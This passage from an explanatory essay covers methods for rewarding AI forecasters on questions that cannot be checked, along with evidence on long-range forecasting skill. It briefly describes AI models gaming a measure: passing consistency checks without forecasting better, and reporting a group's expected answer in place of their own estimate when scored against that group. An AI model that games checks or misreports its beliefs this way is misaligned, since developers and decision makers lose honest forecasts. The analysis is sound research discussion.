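The researchers first tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with an ordinary proper scoring rule. In a second study, the researchers used the method to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody can observe directly. The first study is evidence that the reward motivates people to forecast carefully, but it can't show that the group is right about questions whose answers can't be checked. Srinivasan and colleagues describe experimental results for this family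 of methods as mixed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. For questions that would not resolve in time, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, rewarding participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. An adviser rewarded for predicting one group's forecasts would learn to give that group's answer, and the reward would provide no evidence about which group is right.

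Reciprocal scoring can't reward an adviser for information that the group will never learn. If the adviser estimates the risk at 10% but expects the group to estimate 3%, it scores best by reporting 3%. Developers could ask for both numbers, but the reward would depend only on how well the adviser predicted the group's estimate.

### Markets that settle on the last forecast

A dissenter has a better chance if the reference group can examine the dissenter's evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market around this idea. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and revise the latest one in light of their own evidence. After each revision, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q₁ earns

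r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose the market gives a treaty a 60% chance of lasting until 2050, and a forecaster who has found a loophole lowers this to 20%. If later forecasters take the loophole seriously and the market closes at 30%, the forecaster earns 0.16. If they dismiss it and the market closes at 60%, the forecaster loses 0.38. This market can reward someone for correctly disagreeing with the majority, as long as later forecasters move toward that person's view before it closes.

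Forecasters might try to mislead whoever comes last, especially because confident agreement earns more than hesitant agreement. To prevent this, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's reward depends on a forecaster several steps later. The evidence that arrives in between reduces each forecaster's influence on the final forecast.

The number of later forecasters needed depends on how reliable each person's evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between what a forecaster believes and what they should expect the final forecast to be. If each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. If it points the right way only 60% of the time, which may be more realistic for strategic questions, it takes 149 to guarantee the same gap.

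The proof also assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent conditional on the true answer. Copies of one model that read the same articles would violate the second assumption, so developers couldn't get the guarantee by running 149 such copies.

Honest forecasting is one equilibrium of this market. Another is for everyone to leave the price unchanged, although they would then earn nothing. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market fixes its price. The review discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the replications. The organizers paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. This isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders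 had expected the real results to determine their payments.

Della Penna adds that if payments depend on a crowd's shared record, each adviser has less reason to be truthful as the crowd grows and its information becomes more redundant. Grading each adviser against a label made without its own report avoids this problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments on their market the most important next step.

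### Training on prices and later forecasts

Developers can use a later forecast as a training target without setting up a new market. Suppose today's evidence supports a 40% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2040, and a vote next month has a 40% chance of passing. The chance that the treaty will be in force rises to 70% if the vote passes and falls to 20% if it fails.

Next month's forecast will average 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, so a model scored on its squared error against that forecast should still forecast 40% today. Next month's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.49 for the outcome itself. The model therefore needs only about a quarter as many similar questions to learn equally well, and it can start learning next month instead of in 2040.

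However, the model also learns the later forecaster's mistakes. If traders overreact to a successful vote and push the price to 90%, the average becomes 48%, and more data will only bring the model's forecast closer to 48%. Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, and list thin trading, herding and traders' errors as sources of the bias.

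Lee and colleagues recommend market prices for rare types of event and outcomes for common ones. For example, suppose the true chance is 70% and the market price is always 5 percentage points too high. With five similar events, the observed frequency is typically off by 20 points, so the price is the better guide. The observed frequency becomes the better guide after about 84 events.

For questions without a market, Lee and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast against the model's own later forecast, made after it has read more news. They would apply this even to vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. But a model could confirm its own errors. If it wrongly gives a war no chance this month, it may do the same next month, and training would then treat the first forecast as perfect.

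Levy has tested prices as a training reward. After the two coin-flip runs described earlier, Levy repeated the noisy version with more random seeds. The copies trained on coin flips averaged 65% on the mathematics problems, compared with 75% for a copy trained on the underlying answers and about 67.5% for one rewarded only for its format. In this small experiment, training on noisy outcomes was therefore usually no better than training with no information about the answers.

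This led Levy to train on Polymarket prices, as described earlier. The reward was the log score averaged over the two possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its market price as a probability.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
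| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |

Because Levy also used market prices to evaluate the models, the results can't show whether any of them beat the market. In a separate experiment with real outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy first blamed the noise, but added in October 2026 that the experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the outcome-based results.

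A model rewarded only for matching the market price is penalized for a more accurate forecast when the market is wrong. If the price is 60% and the model has good reason to believe the probability is 80%, its best report is 60%. If developers give equal weight to squared error from the price and from the outcome, its best report is 70%. Lee and colleagues describe another compromise, in which Halawi and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the market price, in the direction of the outcome. With a price of 60% and an outcome of "yes", any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct.

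### Learning from a question while it is still open

New evidence can also reveal mistakes in research before a question resolves. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Milkyway that returns to the same question several times. It compares its notes from each visit and writes itself guidance about what to track, which sources to trust and when to stay uncertain. The guidance can't include a predicted answer. Milkyway doesn't change the model's weights or compute a reward from a price, so this isn't training in the sense used so far.

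One question asked for a measure of migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Milkyway first predicted 35.20, using the wrong statistic. On later visits to the question, it noted that it had no direct figure and then directed itself to the right page. Its final prediction was 5.24, compared with about 27 for each of two versions without this guidance.

The team also compared how much different versions of the agent improved on the same questions between four days and one day before resolution. On 35 questions, the score rose by 14.0 points with the structured guidance, 6.0 with free-form notes and 0.9 with no memory. On another 28 questions, the gains were 16.9, 7.8 and 7.8. These sets are so small that, with 28 questions, three answers going from no marks to full marks would raise the score by more than the 9.1-point gap between structured guidance and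 the alternatives.

This method can help an adviser that disagrees with everyone else, because it never compares the adviser with a group. But it relies on new evidence to reveal old mistakes. An adviser that recommends a risky plan may see only good news until a disaster happens, and could conclude each time it revisits the plan that its earlier doubts were excessive.

### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

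Developers can also test whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, a treaty a 60% chance of following if the bill passes, and both a 20% chance of happening. These forecasts are inconsistent because the chance of both should be 50% × 60% = 30%.

If the adviser had to trade $1 bets at these probabilities, anyone could profit from the inconsistency. A trader buys a bet that both events will happen for 20 cents. The trader also sells two bets: one on the treaty for 60 cents, refundable if the bill fails, and one for 30 cents that pays 60 cents if the bill passes. The table shows the trader's gains in cents.

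| Result | Bet on both | Refundable bet on the treaty | Bet on the bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, treaty follows | +80 | −40 | −30 | +10 |
| Bill passes, no treaty | −20 | +60 | −30 | +10 |
| Bill fails | −20 | 0 | +30 | +10 |

The adviser loses 10 cents whatever happens. It could avoid this by raising its estimate of the chance that both events happen to 30%, or by lowering its estimate of the treaty's chance after the bill passes to 40%. The check doesn't show which number is wrong. Either change would make the adviser coherent, but if the true chance of both events is 5%, it would still be badly wrong.

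*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten consistency checks to several language models, all now old. It measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee under a logarithmic pricing rule. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. The size of the violations on the conditional check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles.

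Other checks were less informative. For the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes this check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check is more informative.

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but their accuracy and their consistency on other checks didn't reliably improve. However, Lee and colleagues report that the winner of a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters improved its forecasts by asking the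 model about related possibilities at the same time, although one winner is weak evidence.

Paleka and colleagues used the checks for evaluation. They suggest that developers could also train on them, but warn that a model might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. The checks don't penalize dissent, because they don't compare a forecast with anyone else's, but a dissenter who is right scores no higher than an equally coherent one who is wrong.

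Consistency checks are more useful when some of the related questions resolve soon. In the earlier example, an adviser gives a treaty a 40% chance of being in force in 2040, rising to 70% if next month's vote passes and falling to 20% if it fails. To be consistent, it must also give the vote a 40% chance of passing. Developers can score that forecast next month, along with many others like it, but they can't test the 70% or the 20% until 2040.

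## Whether skill on short questions carries over to long-range strategy

Developers who can score only questions that resolve soon have to hope that what a model learns from them also helps with longer-range ones. Alexander ran into this problem in July 2026 when trying an AI forecaster from FutureSearch. It gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on similar sources and made the same mistake.

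Evidence on such long horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years, so most people who argue about long-range forecasting just list famous successes or failures. Both lists suffer from hindsight because people choose the examples after learning the outcomes.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

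Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored a rare set of forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. He had asked specialists in world politics how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The team counted people as experts on a topic if it was central to their professional work. Proliferation experts made up 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997.

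The table gives Brier scores. A forecaster who always says 0% would get a Brier score equal to the share of cases in which a change happened.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
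| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse with time, partly because more countries had changed and the questions had become more uncertain. The AUC shows how much skill was lost because it measures only discrimination. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, reports that the proliferation experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to about 0.75, and expertise made little difference.

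The proliferation experts were better at identifying the countries that would go nuclear. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71–75% chance over 25 years, compared with 51–54% from the non-experts. They also gave lower chances to most countries that could have built a bomb but didn't, such as Taiwan (1%, compared with the non-experts' 7%). The reply discusses a suggestion by Solingen, one of the commentators, that non-experts expected any capable country with dangerous neighbours to want the bomb, and gave too little weight to domestic politics and sanctions.

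Treisman, another commentator, suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. Nuclear programmes have fairly well-defined requirements, while borders change for many local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, also points to the technical nature of proliferation. If this is right, whether an adviser's skill lasts over long horizons will depend heavily on the subject.

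The evidence for lasting skill rests on only three countries that went nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues report a significant advantage for the experts (p < 0.001), but they treat 126 combinations of country, forecast year and horizon as separate cases. Pakistan's 1998 tests settled the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997, so these were not three independent successes. The team also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success, and acknowledges that this limits the conclusions.

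Skill at calculating how risk accumulates should carry over. If an event has an independent 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies, and the proliferation experts came closest to it. A model could learn the formula from short questions, but it would still have to judge whether the risk will stay constant.

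We may learn little from a good forecasting record, as forecasts of nuclear war show. In 1997, a group of proliferation experts gave an 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years, and a group of non-experts gave 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' forecasts for 100 years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would barely change an estimate of the 100-year risk. The outcome also doesn't show that the risk was low. Even if the risk were 5% every year, there would be a 28% chance of no nuclear use in 25 years.

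### Accurate forecasters who disagree about 2100

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about both the near and the distant future. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. It then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about risks to humanity by 2100.

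The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Short-run records therefore gave no reason to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% estimate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion also did little to change either side's view.

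This leaves open whether forecasting skill carries over. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill to compare. By the earlier sample-size formula, even a test using all 169 participants could detect only a correlation of about 0.22 or more, and luck in the 38 outcomes would make any real correlation look smaller. No one yet knows who is right about 2100, so the institute could compare accuracy only with people's opinions.

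In the near-term results, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that persisted. The outcome-trained models described earlier may have learned to rely on similar rules, which would make them badly wrong about the upheavals that a long-range strategy has to allow for.

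### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is the clearest case of rapid change in the tournament. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
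| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. But all four AI results were better than expected. These results share a cause, the general progress of AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

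*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate set of forecasts that Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on such tests. The superforecasters were furthest off, although they were chosen for their forecasting record on other subjects.

The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, and AI then solved one.

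Calling a low-probability forecast bad only because the event happened would be outcome bias. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* makes the same point about a 20% forecast, which can be excellent even if the event happens, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Someone who makes twenty independent, perfectly calibrated 5% forecasts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen.

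The result is still some evidence. Suppose an evaluator thought it equally likely that the information available that summer supported a 5% chance or a 30% chance. If the evaluator had picked this forecast before knowing the outcome, the event would raise the probability of the 30% view from 50% to 86%. But people remember this forecast because it failed, so the calculation overstates what they can learn from it. A fair test would be to collect every forecast of AI progress from that summer and count how often events given a 5% chance happened. A judge who didn't know the outcome could also examine what the forecasters knew about AI's mathematical ability at the time.

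The stronger reason for concern is that forecasters made the same kind of mistake in 2021–2023 and again in 2022–2025. Even so, Alexander reports that some experts see no problem with forecasts of AI.

Teaching a model to extrapolate more boldly could cause the opposite mistake. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) examined quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. More capable models made worse forecasts of the full range of possible results because they expected the growth to continue and raised their highest estimates too far. The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation.

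Yes-or-no scoring can hide this problem. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases. One gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the other gives a 10% chance of more than 500,000. They get the same score on the question about 1,000 cases, but a hospital would prepare very differently for each forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that the more capable models looked better when the same forecasts were scored at a single threshold. Most of the outcome-based training described earlier used yes-or-no questions, so it might not reveal or correct such errors.

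### From "what will happen" to "what if"

Decision makers rarely need just one probability. As de Neufville explains, they also need to know why something is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. A government worried about an Iranian bomb, for example, wants to know how tightening or relaxing sanctions would change the chance of one.

In its test around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models were weaker at such conditional questions. According to Alexander, the models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. Good scores on ordinary questions therefore didn't guarantee good answers to the questions that matter most for strategy.

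The models in that test are now old, and the institute expects better measurements within months of Alexander's November 2026 essay. But developers can't assume the gap has closed just because ordinary forecasts have improved.

### Worlds that can be replayed

Researchers can play a computer game forward from the same point more than once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report of its state. The forecaster then answers questions about the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game to resolve the questions.

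Lee and colleagues score each forecast against a single continuation of the game. For future work, they propose continuing the same saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against how often the event happened.

Averaging each forecast's log score over several continuations would reduce the role of luck in the reward. In the earlier example, the event had a true chance of 70% and the rollouts forecast 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The 70% forecast never had the best log score after a single outcome, but it has the best average score whenever the event happens in between about 65% and 81% of the continuations.

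| Continuations of the same game | Chance that the 70% forecast earns the highest reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The same method works for recommendations. In the earlier choice between safe advice and risky advice with a rare, ruinous loss, the risky advice was almost certain to look worse only after 1,000 decisions. In a game, developers could get that evidence by replaying a single decision 1,000 times with each option.

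Researchers can also use replays to measure the effect of a single decision, by loading a saved game, changing one thing and comparing what follows. Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic in one test and gave the civilization 500 extra gold in another. They told nine models about each change, and on average every model's forecasts moved closer to what happened in the altered games.

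The forecasts may still have been poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 when told about the change of government. It scored 0.165 when given a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone doesn't explain the worse score. Perhaps the altered games were much harder to predict and the model adjusted too little. Lee and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, and they are too limited to settle the question.

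Long horizons were difficult even without any changes. The nine models, all from 2025, had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns. At 210 turns it was 0.264, worse than answering 50% to every question. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the errors. At the longest horizons, about half of the civilizations' treasuries ended below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts. An adviser that so badly underestimated the risk of running out of money could recommend very reckless plans.

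Models that ranked higher on ForecastBench, which tests forecasts of real events, also tended to rank higher in the game Freeciv, with a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns, and 0.48 at 210. Generally more capable models also did better in the game, so these figures don't show that training on short real-world questions would improve long-range forecasts.

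### What a game leaves out

Replaying a game many times averages out luck but doesn't correct mistakes in the game's rules. If a surprise attack succeeds 70% of the time in the game but would succeed only 40% of the time in reality, a million replays would make an adviser more certain of the 70% figure. The adviser would also learn the game's assumptions about rare disasters, as with the simulated investment discussed earlier.

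Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. An adviser could learn to exploit a weakness that a real government would notice after the first attempt. Freeciv games also have a score, but people who disagree about how to govern advanced AI disagree partly about what a good result would be, and replaying a game can't settle that disagreement.

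A game is more useful for studying whether skill on short questions carries over to long ones. Developers could train one copy of a model on questions 30 turns ahead and another on questions 210 turns ahead, then test both on 210-turn questions in new games. If the first copy did nearly as well as the second, it would have learned most of what it needed from short questions, at least in a world with fixed rules. Developers could then repeat the test with rules that change partway through the new games, to see whether either copy stopped relying on trends that no longer held.
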